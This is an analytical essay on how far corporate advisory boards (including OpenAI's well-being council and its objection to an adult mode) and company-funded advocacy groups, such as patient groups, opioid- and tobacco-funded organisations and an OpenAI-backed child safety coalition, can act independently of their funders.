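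From 2016, a panel of independent reviewers examined the work that DeepMind Health, a British unit of Google's AI lab DeepMind, did with the National Health Service, and published annual reports. In their 2018 report, the reviewers warned that the company could gain excessive monopoly power and asked it to be clearer about its links with Google's parent company, Alphabet. Later that year, Google took over the unit's main health product and the panel ended. The reorganisation had other motives, so it was probably not a punishment for the criticism, but it removed the people best placed to say whether Google had dealt with their concerns.

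Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had the most eventful board. Axon appointed the members and paid each $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended, which came to $15,000 a year for the usual two meetings. The board published reports, and in 2019 Axon accepted its advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. This is good evidence that a purely advisory board can stop a product, at least for a while.

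In June 2022, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. A majority of Axon's advisory board had recently voted against even a small police trial of such drones, and Axon had not consulted the board about using them in schools. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. One of them was Miles Brundage, who later worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Axon then created a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

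Meta's Oversight Board is the only one of the five that can make binding decisions. If it rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond publicly to the board's broader recommendations, though it can reject them. Users can appeal directly to the board, which selects its own cases, so Meta cannot keep an issue from the board by not referring it.

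In 2021 the Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. It upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and required the company to decide on a proper penalty within six months. Facebook set a term of two years. The board could not make Facebook explain its product, however. During its review, the company declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about how the design of its news feed had affected the reach of Trump's posts.

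The board's power to overturn decisions about posts also gives it little control over policy. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the changes as hasty, but could not reverse them. The board also relies on Meta for money, and in 2022 the company promised another $150 million to the board's trust.

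### OpenAI's council and adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025, while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* describes eight members from fields including psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. Belanger (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* that none of them was a suicide prevention specialist.

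OpenAI's well-being council was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI through regular check-ins and meetings. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," which leaves it free to reject any advice. The announcement did not list any decisions that had to go to the council, give the council a right to publish, or commit OpenAI to answering it.

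Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised Altman's staff, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The council had held its first session only the week before.

The *Journal* reported that OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026 and that the members unanimously objected. They argued that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming close bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. The Decoder calls the objection a vote in one place and says the members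 "pushed back" in another, so there may not have been a formal vote.

In early March OpenAI postponed the feature. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

Much of this account comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI has publicly confirmed that it created the council and that it planned and then delayed adult mode. It said the March delay would let it "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It also told the *Financial Times* that it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). When TechCrunch asked about shelving the product, OpenAI had "nothing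 further to add", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026).

The *Journal* is the source for the January meeting, the council's unanimity and the "suicide coach" remark. OpenAI responded to the *Journal* about other matters, such as how well its software estimates users' ages, but the coverage includes no company statement confirming or denying the council's objection. The account is specific, but the several outlets that repeated it all relied on the *Journal*'s investigation.

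OpenAI had still not set a launch date by September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The council seems to have survived the dispute. Mathilde Cerioli, one of its original members, spoke in October on an OpenAI panel about teenagers (Langreo, *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*, 2026).

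By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement named six members instead of eight. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist, was no longer on the list, although his profile in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* had named him as a member in January. The announcement gives no reason for the change, which may be unrelated to adult mode.

### Whether the council had any effect

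The argument that the council influenced OpenAI is based on timing and the company's stated plans. OpenAI postponed adult mode about two months after the council objected, and it promised research that covers emotional attachment, one of the council's two main worries.

But adult mode already had problems before the January meeting. OpenAI had first scheduled it for December 2025 and missed that date. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. The *Journal* reported that the age-estimation software had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would let in about 12 million of them.

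Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for what The Next Web quotes as a "relatively small upside". Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly the deciding factors. In the same week, OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) interprets all three decisions as preparation for selling shares to the public. A common business motive explains the timing better than the council's advice does, since OpenAI was also cutting back on products unrelated to erotica.

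The council's arguments weren't new to OpenAI either. Within days of Altman's announcement, the businessman Mark Cuban publicly doubted that the company could keep children out and worried about psychological harm to young adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The council could add expertise, and its objection could embarrass OpenAI because the company had chosen these advisers itself. The embarrassment was small while the objection stayed private. It grew when the *Journal* published the objection, after the early March postponement but before the report that OpenAI had shelved the feature.

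The council probably added to the pressure on OpenAI, and the leak may have mattered more than the meeting. There is no good evidence that the council's advice alone would have stopped the launch, and the reported response in January suggests it would not have.

The council's influence is easier to see on features OpenAI already wanted. Before the council was formally created, the company consulted some of its future members on which parental controls to build first and how to word warnings to parents. OpenAI also credits the council with helping to shape Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to alert if that adult may be in danger. The council was one of many advisers on the feature, and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* also credits a network of more than 260 physicians and several outside organisations. These improvements may be valuable, but a company has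 little reason to resist advice on how to do what it has already decided to do.

### The five boards compared

| | Google's council | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members? | Google | DeepMind | Axon | A committee set up by Meta, then largely the board itself | OpenAI |
| Who funded it? | Google | DeepMind | Axon | A trust funded by Meta | OpenAI |
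| Could the company keep a plan from it? | Yes | Less easily, as reviewers could examine the unit's work | Yes | Plans yes, but users can bring cases about posts | Yes |
| Could it publish? | It planned summaries | Yes, yearly reports | Yes, it published reports | Yes | No right announced |
| Did the company have to answer? | No | No | No | Yes | No duty announced |
| Were its decisions binding? | No | No | No | Yes, on individual posts | No |
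| Who could end it? | Google | DeepMind or Google | Axon | The trust protects it, but Meta controls new funding | OpenAI |

OpenAI's council has the fewest announced powers of the five, even though it was created last, when the fate of the earlier boards was well known. OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, which has had the authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns since 2024, but its members sit on the nonprofit's board of directors and are not outside advisers like the council's.

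The five examples cannot show which rule matters most, because the only board with binding powers is also the only one with a trust, its own budget and cases that arrive without the company's help. Axon's board is more informative because the company and, broadly, the rules stayed the same throughout. Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition in 2019 and disregarded it on drones in 2022. If a company is free to ignore its board, the fact that it followed advice in the past is only weak evidence that it will do so again.

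### Captured boards and ignored boards

A captured advisory board can look identical to an ignored one from outside, because in both cases the company launches the product and mentions that it consulted experts. The captured board gives the company the advice it wants or keeps quiet when it should object, while the ignored board gives unwelcome advice that changes nothing.

To tell whether a board has been captured, outsiders need to know what it advised as well as what the company did. Axon's board was plainly not captured in 2022, since a majority had opposed the drone trial and most of its members resigned. If the *Journal*'s account is right, OpenAI's council wasn't captured in January 2026 either, since all its members gave OpenAI unwelcome advice even though the company had selected every one of them.

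A company can still benefit from a board it ignores. On February 27, about a month after the reported objection, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) named the council among the experts the company was working with closely, but did not mention adult mode. Readers could reasonably have concluded that the council was content with OpenAI's direction. The members may have had a duty of confidentiality, or may have thought they would achieve more by staying quiet. But if advisers object only in private while the company cites them in public, their public silence helps the company, as it did at the Council for Tobacco Research.

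Members can make it harder for a company to present their membership as approval by publishing a statement about what joining means, which takes almost no effort. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by results they can verify.

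Captured boards and ignored boards need different remedies. For a captured board, the company should give up control over appointments, renewals and pay. Stronger powers would make things worse, because the public would put more trust in a body that tells the company what it wants to hear. An ignored board needs the power to make the company bring plans to it, answer its advice or wait for its approval. More independence does little for such a board, because its members already say what they think.

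Outsiders should judge a board's influence mainly by how the company responds to recommendations that would cost it money or delay a launch. The number of accepted recommendations will not distinguish a captured board from an influential one. If a company follows 19 of 20 recommendations, but those 19 concern the wording of warnings and the one it rejects opposes a profitable product, the board has little power.

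### What resignation achieves and what it costs

Members of a board without formal powers can still resign in public. Doing so alerts outsiders that something is wrong and deprives the company of the credibility it got from having them on its board. Their criticism is more persuasive than that of most critics because they have seen more of the company and gave up a position to speak.

Resignations appear to have worked most clearly at Axon, which paused its drone project at about the same time as the board members left. But the public was already criticising the plan, so it is hard to say how much the resignations added. At Google, Acquisti's departure coincided with the much larger employee protest.

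Board members can resign in protest only once. After that, they no longer see confidential plans, can't check whether the company keeps its promises, and have no say in its next decision. The members who resigned from Axon's board had no role in whatever the company did with the drones after the pause.

Resignations can also leave a more compliant board. Suppose five of eight members are willing to oppose a company and three usually support it. If the five resign, only the three supporters remain, and the company can appoint replacements who know why the seats are empty, which is industrial selection on a small scale. This works less well for the company if nearly everyone leaves together, as at Axon, because it can no longer plausibly claim to have a functioning board.

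Board members who resign give up different amounts of pay. A member of Axon's board gave up about $15,000 a year, while members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums. Members who resign may also lose contact with researchers at the company and, if they become known as difficult, invitations from other companies. These losses make a resignation more convincing, but they also discourage people from resigning over anything less than a serious breach.

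A member who leaves quietly puts almost no pressure on the company. If the two people missing from OpenAI's list did resign, outsiders have not learned why. Before joining, advisers should make sure they can publicly explain why they leave, even if they have to keep technical details secret. The right to publish dissents while staying on would often be better, since members could then object more than once.

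### The case for private advice without binding powers

Companies can reasonably defend weak boards. Managers may show unfinished plans to advisers who will keep them confidential, and a bad idea is easiest to drop before the company announces it. Executives may also change their minds more easily if they do not have to admit a mistake in public. Schuett and colleagues note that a board often depends on good relations with the company's management, especially if it can only advise.

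Private advice also produces successes that outsiders never hear about. If a board privately persuades a company to drop nine bad products and fails to stop the tenth, the press will report only the tenth. The five cases here therefore probably make private advice look less effective than it is.

A company can always claim that its advisory board has had successes outsiders can't see. It could support the claim by publishing each year how many recommendations it received, how many would have delayed or stopped a product, and how many of those it followed. These numbers would reveal no trade secrets. The board should approve them, because otherwise the company could count every suggestion about wording as a success.

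Private advice seems weakest after a chief executive has made a public commitment. Altman announced adult mode about three months before the reported meeting, so following the council's advice would have meant backing down publicly. An early private conversation helps only if the company must have it before announcing the product.

Giving a board binding powers may make some companies less willing to consult it. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board that could overrule them. A company might also keep such a board but bring it fewer questions, which would be harder to notice than dropping it. A duty to refer certain decisions to the board therefore matters as much as the board's power to decide them.

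Meta's board shows that a company will accept binding decisions if they are narrow enough. When outsiders rule on individual posts, Meta avoids some of the blame for unpopular choices, and a single ruling rarely does it much harm. OpenAI would have far more to lose if a board could veto its products.

Public disputes do not seem to stop companies from seeking outside advice. Axon created another council after its board collapsed. In September 2026, six months after the press reported the adult mode dispute, OpenAI announced an outside group to guide how it reviews and communicates mathematical results (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). But Axon's new council covers only some products, and advice on mathematics is less likely to threaten OpenAI's revenue than advice on erotica, so companies may respond to conflict by seeking advice on less sensitive subjects.

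A company can give its advisory council more power than a private adviser has, but less than a veto. For example, it could agree to show the council any feature that involves minors, sexual content or emotional attachment before announcing it. If most members objected, the company would have to reply in writing and wait, say, 60 days before launching. It could then go ahead, but the council could publish its objection and the company's reply. Similarly, members of US drug advisory committees vote in public, but the regulator doesn't have to follow their vote.

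This would leave OpenAI responsible for its decisions, as it wants to be. Executives could still discuss early ideas in confidence, because only a formal objection to a planned launch would become public. The main drawbacks for the company would be a delay and the risk of losing a public argument. If a company refused even that, its advisers would have good reason to question why it wanted to use their names.

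## Company money in advocacy groups and civil society

Unlike members of an advisory board, an advocacy group speaks for other people, such as patients, parents or a minority community. Legislators and regulators often trust these groups because they have no product to sell, and that trust makes the groups' support valuable to companies. Researchers have studied company funding most closely in patient groups, which are nonprofits representing people with a particular illness or health care users in general.

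### How many patient groups take drug company money

*Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies, nearly all from rich countries. Fifteen of them estimated what share of groups took money from drug or device makers. The estimates ranged from 20% (12 of 61 Australian groups for rare diseases) to 83% (86 of 104 US groups), which was too much variation for a meaningful average. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) covered much of the same research and reported medians of 62% in studies that sent groups a questionnaire and 75% in studies that searched their websites.

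Many groups take some company money without depending on it. Khabsa and colleagues cite a US survey in which 67% of groups had industry funding, but only about 12% got more than half their money from it. Some umbrella bodies, which represent many patient groups, depend on it far more. In 2022, industry supplied 98% of the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations' funding and two-thirds of the European Patients' Forum's (Hennessy, Fahey and Larkin, 2024, *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*).

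In the four studies that checked, 27% of industry-funded groups disclosed this money on their websites (95% confidence interval 24% to 31%). Those studies appeared between 2008 and 2012, so the rate may have risen since. Groups disclose more when they are required to. At meetings of the US Food and Drug Administration, 20 of 22 speakers with financial ties disclosed them. But when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) consulted on opioid prescribing, none of the nine patient groups funded by opioid makers disclosed the funding. Fabbri and colleagues think the difference reflects the two agencies' rules.

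### How closely the money follows products

In Britain, 74 drug companies paid 341 patient groups a total of £22.6 million in 2020. *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK* (Gentilini and Parvanova, 2023) compared each group's illness with the paying company's products and found that 90% of the money went to groups for illnesses that the company already had a drug for or was trying to treat. This includes loose matches, such as a company with a drug for one blood cancer paying a charity that covers all blood cancers. Exact matches made up a little over half of the payments. Large companies also sell so many drugs that some matches would occur by chance.

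Swedish payments show a similar pattern. Mulinari, Vilhelmsson and colleagues (2020) found in *Five years of pharmaceutical industry funding of patient organisations in Sweden* that 46 drug companies paid 77 patient groups €6.4 million between 2014 and 2018. Three areas of medicine (cancer, hormonal and metabolic disorders, and infections) accounted for 63% of new drugs and 56% of the money.

Companies have ordinary reasons to fund groups in the areas where they work. A company developing an epilepsy drug needs people with epilepsy to join its trials and explain which symptoms matter most to them. The match between payments and products therefore shows a commercial motive, but not whether the money changes what a group does. A group's income does depend partly on whether its illness is profitable to treat. Groups for rare diseases, which affect less than 5% of the population, received about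 a fifth of the British money, and some drugs for these diseases are very expensive. These groups also relied on fewer companies than other groups did.

Most of the Swedish payments were small, with a median of €2,411, but a few groups relied heavily on one donor. The Swedish Breast Cancer Association received 74% of its drug company money over the five years from Pfizer. A single payment of €353,179, for a website to provide information and support advocacy, made up more than half of the association's total.

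### Whether funded groups take different positions

Fabbri and colleagues found only four studies that examined both a group's funding and its position on a disputed issue or the information it gave the public. Three of them compared funded with unfunded groups:

| Issue | Funded groups | Unfunded groups |
|---|---|---|
| EU proposal to give drug companies a larger role in informing patients | 6 of 6 in favour | 0 of 5 in favour |
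| CDC guideline to reduce harm from opioids | 4 of 9 in favour | 15 of 17 in favour |
| Possible harms of breast screening covered on the group's website, out of 17 | 3.7 on average | 10 on average |

The European result seems unlikely to be due to chance, even with a small sample. If six supporters were spread at random among the eleven groups, they would match the six funded groups only once in 462 tries. But funded and unfunded groups gave similar answers to the study's two more specific questions about advertising. The opioid result would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The screening result, based on only 16 groups, was not statistically significant.

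The fourth study found that 75% of the patient groups that opposed a US plan to cut spending on expensive drugs had industry money, but it had no comparison group. That share is within the range that other studies found for patient groups in general, so opponents of the plan may have been no more likely than other groups to have industry funding. The reviewers rated the evidence on positions as very low in quality.

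Khabsa and colleagues describe a study of 112 appearances by patients and advocates at US meetings on painkillers and anaesthetics. Speakers who disclosed a conflict of interest had six times the odds of supporting the drug's approval compared with those who did not, but the confidence interval was very wide (1.29 to 28.56).

Company funding made no visible difference to how Canadian patient groups judged drugs. *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin, 2019) examined 268 submissions to the bodies that advise public health plans on which drugs to pay for. Groups with money from the drug's maker were positive in 88% of their submissions (191 of 216), and those with no company ties in 96% (22 of 23). However, patients usually want access to new treatments whether or not anyone funds their group, and when almost all submissions are positive,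 a study can hardly detect a tendency among funded groups to be more positive.

Independence is easier to judge on issues where patients and companies want different things, such as prices or warnings about side effects. A cancer coalition in Quebec successfully lobbied the health minister to fund three lung cancer drugs after an official body had advised against it because of their cost. The coalition received money from 13 companies, including the makers of all three drugs, and sought 60% to 65% of its 2011 budget from the industry. Researchers found repeated efforts to make insurers pay for cancer drugs, but no sign that the coalition had asked manufacturers to lower prices. By contrast, some HIV groups opposed drug makers on price and helped bring prices down.

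### Friendly groups or changed minds

A company may fund groups that already agree with it, which is industrial selection applied to advocacy. Even a clear difference between funded and unfunded groups would therefore not show that money had changed anyone's position.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by tracking whether groups' positions shift after a first grant or after the money stops. All 26 studies in the 2020 review looked at groups at only one point in time. The evidence has not improved much since then. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* (Gentilini, Parvanova and colleagues, 2026) found 61 relevant papers, 30 of them on conflicts of interest involving the drug industry. It lists only one, Lexchin's, under industry's influence on what patient groups say about paying for drugs.

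Company money may change a group's positions, or companies may fund groups that already agree with them. The difference matters less to the public than to the groups, because either way the funded groups can hire staff, attend hearings and answer journalists' calls, while the others struggle to be heard. But it does affect the remedy, since rules that protect a group from pressure would help only if the money changes its positions.

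### Opioid makers and pain groups

In February 2018, US Senator Claire McCaskill published an investigation into payments by the makers of five leading opioid painkillers. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the companies had spent more than $10 million between 2012 and 2017 on 14 advocacy groups and affiliated doctors. Nearly $9 million of this went to the groups. Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, was the largest donor, at about $4 million. The U.S. Pain Foundation was the largest recipient, with about $2.9 million, most of it from Insys, which sold a fentanyl spray.

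McCaskill's report said many of the groups had played down the risk of addiction and promoted opioids for long-term pain. Some had lobbied against limits on prescribing or opposed efforts to hold doctors and company executives responsible for overprescribing. Several had criticised the CDC's 2016 guideline, which advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and to prescribe the lowest effective dose.

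Representatives of some of the companies replied that they had set no conditions on the money and had not forced anyone to advocate for their products. This may well be true, but a company that chooses sympathetic groups does not need conditions. Some of the groups' concerns were reasonable, and in 2019 the CDC warned that doctors were misapplying its guideline by cutting patients' doses too abruptly. But the companies gained from the groups' opposition whether or not it was sincere, and the groups with opioid company funding that commented on the draft guideline did not disclose that funding.

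Drug and device makers supplied 90% of the American Pain Foundation's funding in 2010, as journalists at ProPublica and the *Washington Post* discovered. The foundation supported the drug industry in court and published guides that minimised the harms of opioids while stressing those of other painkillers. It closed in 2012 after the Senate Finance Committee asked about its finances, evidently unable to withstand scrutiny of its main source of money.

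McCaskill's report did not examine some of the largest opioid companies, so its sums were only part of the total. *Opioid Funding* (William Wagner, 2021) reports that a later Finance Committee inquiry put opioid makers' payments to nonprofits that advocate treating pain with medication at $65 million since 1997.

### Tobacco money and civil rights groups

US tobacco companies donated for decades to African American organisations, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the National Urban League. They had also hired black workers and advertised in black newspapers when many other large companies would not, so some leaders had good reason to see them as allies.

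Valerie Yerger and Ruth Malone, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, searched more than 700 internal tobacco industry documents for a study published in 2002. They found that tobacco companies had built ties with virtually every African American leadership organisation. The companies wanted to sell more cigarettes to black customers, use black leaders to defend the industry's positions, and weaken efforts to control tobacco.

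An organisation could help with that last aim by saying nothing about smoking. Black men died of lung cancer at a higher rate than white men throughout this period, yet few of the organisations that took tobacco money made smoking a priority. It is hard to know how far the donations were responsible, because a civil rights group has to choose between voting rights, housing, policing and many other causes, and might have neglected smoking anyway. Studies that compare groups' public statements would miss any such effect, because a silent group makes no statement to compare.

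Organisations that had received tobacco money later took different positions on restricting menthol cigarettes, which most black smokers use. In 2016, the NAACP voted to support state and local limits. The National Action Network, a civil rights group led by Al Sharpton that has received money from the cigarette maker Reynolds, argued against a menthol ban in New York in 2019. Sharpton warned that a ban would give the police another reason to confront black people. Many people with no link to the industry shared that worry, so the donation does not prove the argument insincere, but Reynolds had a reason to help someone making it reach a larger audience.

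### A child safety coalition funded by OpenAI

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, had co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. The two organisations then prepared rival ballot initiatives and merged them in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

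The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety organisations to endorse a set of similar proposals. Neither its messages to them nor the marketing on its website mentioned OpenAI. The *San Francisco Standard* later reported that OpenAI had funded the whole coalition, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI ...*. The company had pledged $10 million to promote the act, though it is unclear how much went to the coalition. One nonprofit leader told the *Standard* that discovering the connection left "a very grimy feeling".

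Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition and that at least two organisations withdrew their support. Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, found out about OpenAI's role beforehand and declined to join. He did not want the company to write its own rules for dealing with children. Both articles rely on the *Standard*'s reporting. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

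OpenAI disclosed its role to the state. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), which it filed in California in January, gives the coalition's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone could have found this in the state's campaign records, but a small charity is unlikely to search them before replying to an email about child safety. The people who wrote to the charity could have disclosed OpenAI's role in one sentence.

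A front group is an organisation that is presented as independent although a company founded, funds or directs it. If the accounts of the emails and website are accurate, the coalition was a front group in its dealings with possible allies, even though its legal paperwork named the sponsor. The omission also made the endorsements less meaningful, because legislators who saw a list of child safety groups could not tell which ones would still have supported the proposals if they had known who was paying.

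The coalition's conduct falls short of OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that advocacy groups should be "honest about whom they represent" and should not use astroturfing, which disguises an organised campaign as a spontaneous popular movement. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, who also signed the January form, complained that groups opposing the company would not reveal who was "really funding them". Her complaint is reasonable, since a rival's money can distort advocacy too, but the same standard applies to groups that OpenAI funds.

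### Common Sense Media's two relationships with OpenAI

Unlike the coalition, Common Sense Media existed long before OpenAI, has its own staff and supporters, and had fought the company over legislation. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote the merged measure itself. The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent on them, give parents more control, and undergo independent safety audits each year. The state's attorney general would have enforced it.

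LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child safety groups thought the protections were too weak. In March 2026, a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) argued that the measure covered too few harms, limited families' ability to sue, and set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them. The limit on lawsuits mattered to OpenAI because at least seven families had sued it over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT.

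Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) quotes Common Sense's chief executive, Jim Steyer, calling the compromise "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history". There were also practical reasons to compromise. Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill because he feared its restrictions might amount to a ban on children using chatbots, and a contest between two similar initiatives could have confused voters and defeated both.

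Neither side's argument settles whether Common Sense gave up too much. Advocacy groups, including those with no company money, often accept weaker terms to get a law passed. Comparing the merged measure with Common Sense's own initiative, clause by clause, would help establish what the group got in return for each concession. A concession on lawsuits deserves particular attention because it would save the company money and parents would be unlikely to ask for it.

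Common Sense also runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products that children use. The institute names Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders. It bars funders' employees from its advisory board and has published unfavourable ratings of funders' products. In November 2025, Common Sense and a Stanford laboratory had already judged OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and two other chatbots unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health help.

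These are better safeguards than the coalition had. Parents can see who paid and take that into account, and the ratings are evidence that funding does not prevent criticism. The institute's funders also compete with one another, so a bad rating for one may please another. Its independence will be clearer when the first grants end and outsiders can see whether the companies it rated badly renew them.

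Rules about the institute's advisory board do not cover Common Sense's political work. A harsh rating embarrasses OpenAI and may lose it some customers, but a law that makes it easier for families to sue could do it far more harm. Common Sense could therefore rate ChatGPT honestly and still hesitate to oppose OpenAI in the legislature. There is no evidence that the grant has had this effect, and the joint measure has another plausible explanation. Common Sense could make the suspicion easier to dismiss by having people with no role in fundraising decide its position on bills that affect its donors.

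### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds many groups that have nothing to do with testing AI. In December 2025, it announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 US community organisations through its People-First AI Fund. Nearly 3,000 had applied. Recipients could spend the money on rent, salaries or whatever else they needed.

The average grant was about $195,000. The fund accepted organisations with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million, so an average grant would equal 39% of a year's budget for the smallest and about 2% for the largest. A small charity could easily come to depend on such a grant if the foundation renewed it. But most recipients were not watchdogs of the AI industry, and many would have had little to say about OpenAI even without the grant.

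Critics worried about the timing of the fund, which OpenAI announced in July 2025 while it was negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its plan to restructure. Dozens of California nonprofits had asked the state to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Such a large fund gave every nonprofit that hoped for a grant, not just the 208 that received one, a reason to stay out of the dispute. Around the same time, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. The company said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, had funded them. Groups deciding whether to speak could see that criticism might lose them a grant and bring them a legal bill, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended the combination.

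OpenAI's foundation is legally separate from the company that sells ChatGPT, but largely the same people run both. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, reports that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. A nonprofit that wants to stay independent of OpenAI therefore gains little by taking the foundation's money instead of the company's. The foundation could reduce this problem by letting an outside body choose the recipients, as an arm's-length fund does.

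OpenAI has offered better terms for some research. In November 2026, the company pledged $2 million to a scientific network that studies how AI affects children. Research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* says the money will help develop shared tools for measuring risks and opportunities. Advocacy groups could ask a donor for a similar promise not to object if they campaign against its products or the laws it favours.

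### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

A company can also influence civil society groups without paying them, by inviting them into a shared organisation. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice with academics and nonprofits. By 2024 it had 126 partner organisations in 16 countries.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership in October 2020. It said in its resignation letter that it had learned from other members but had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that civil society's role within the organisation was shrinking. Access Now wanted a ban on face recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance. It would be difficult for a body that includes companies selling such technology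 to support that ban.

Access Now complained that taking part in the partnership took up its time and lent the companies credibility while producing little change. It did not accuse the companies of buying anyone's opinion. Members of an ignored advisory board face the same problem, but Access Now could leave without endangering its work because it had its own funding and a public campaign to return to. A group that relied on the partnership for money or for meetings with companies would have found it much harder to leave. Other nonprofits stayed, and some of them may have had more influence or expected less.

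### What separates the stronger cases from the weaker ones

| | Money from one company | Purpose of the money | What outsiders could know | Opposition to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish Breast Cancer Association | Pfizer gave 74% of its drug company money | Pfizer's money was mostly for one website | Payments appear in a public database | Not studied |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI reportedly gave all of it | Promoting proposals that OpenAI supported | State records named OpenAI, but recruiting messages did not | None reported |
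| Youth AI Safety Institute | Several funders, including Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation | Testing AI products for children | The institute names its funders | Unfavourable ratings of funders' products |
| People-First AI Fund recipients | An average grant is 2% to 39% of a year's budget | Anything the group needs | The foundation published the recipients | Varies by group |

The simplest measure of a group's financial dependence is the share of its budget that comes from one company. Until 2017, Canada's review of cancer drugs refused submissions from patient groups that got more than half of their operating funds from a single drug company. Half is a generous limit, since few groups could lose even a third of their income without laying off staff. A single-company limit also misses dependence on a whole industry. If five drug companies each supply 18% of a group's money, the group gets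 90% of its money from companies that all oppose price controls. A group should therefore add up the contributions from all donors that want the same outcome on an issue.

Restricted and general grants carry different risks. A restricted grant pays for a particular project and lets the company choose the subject, so an association might have a website about treatments but nobody working on their price. A general grant leaves that choice to the group, but it often pays for salaries, so losing it can threaten the whole organisation. General grants are usually better for independence if they are small relative to the group's budget and last several years. When a company offers a large sum at short notice, a one-off project may be safer, because the group can finish it and go on as before.

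Donors and recipients also need to disclose the money early enough for other people to act on it. Anyone who checked the state records could see OpenAI's role in the coalition's registered name, but several groups discovered it only after they had given their support. A campaign that seeks endorsements should name its main funders in its first message. The high rate of disclosure at the Food and Drug Administration's meetings suggests that many groups will reveal their funding when asked, so organisations should ask before they sign.

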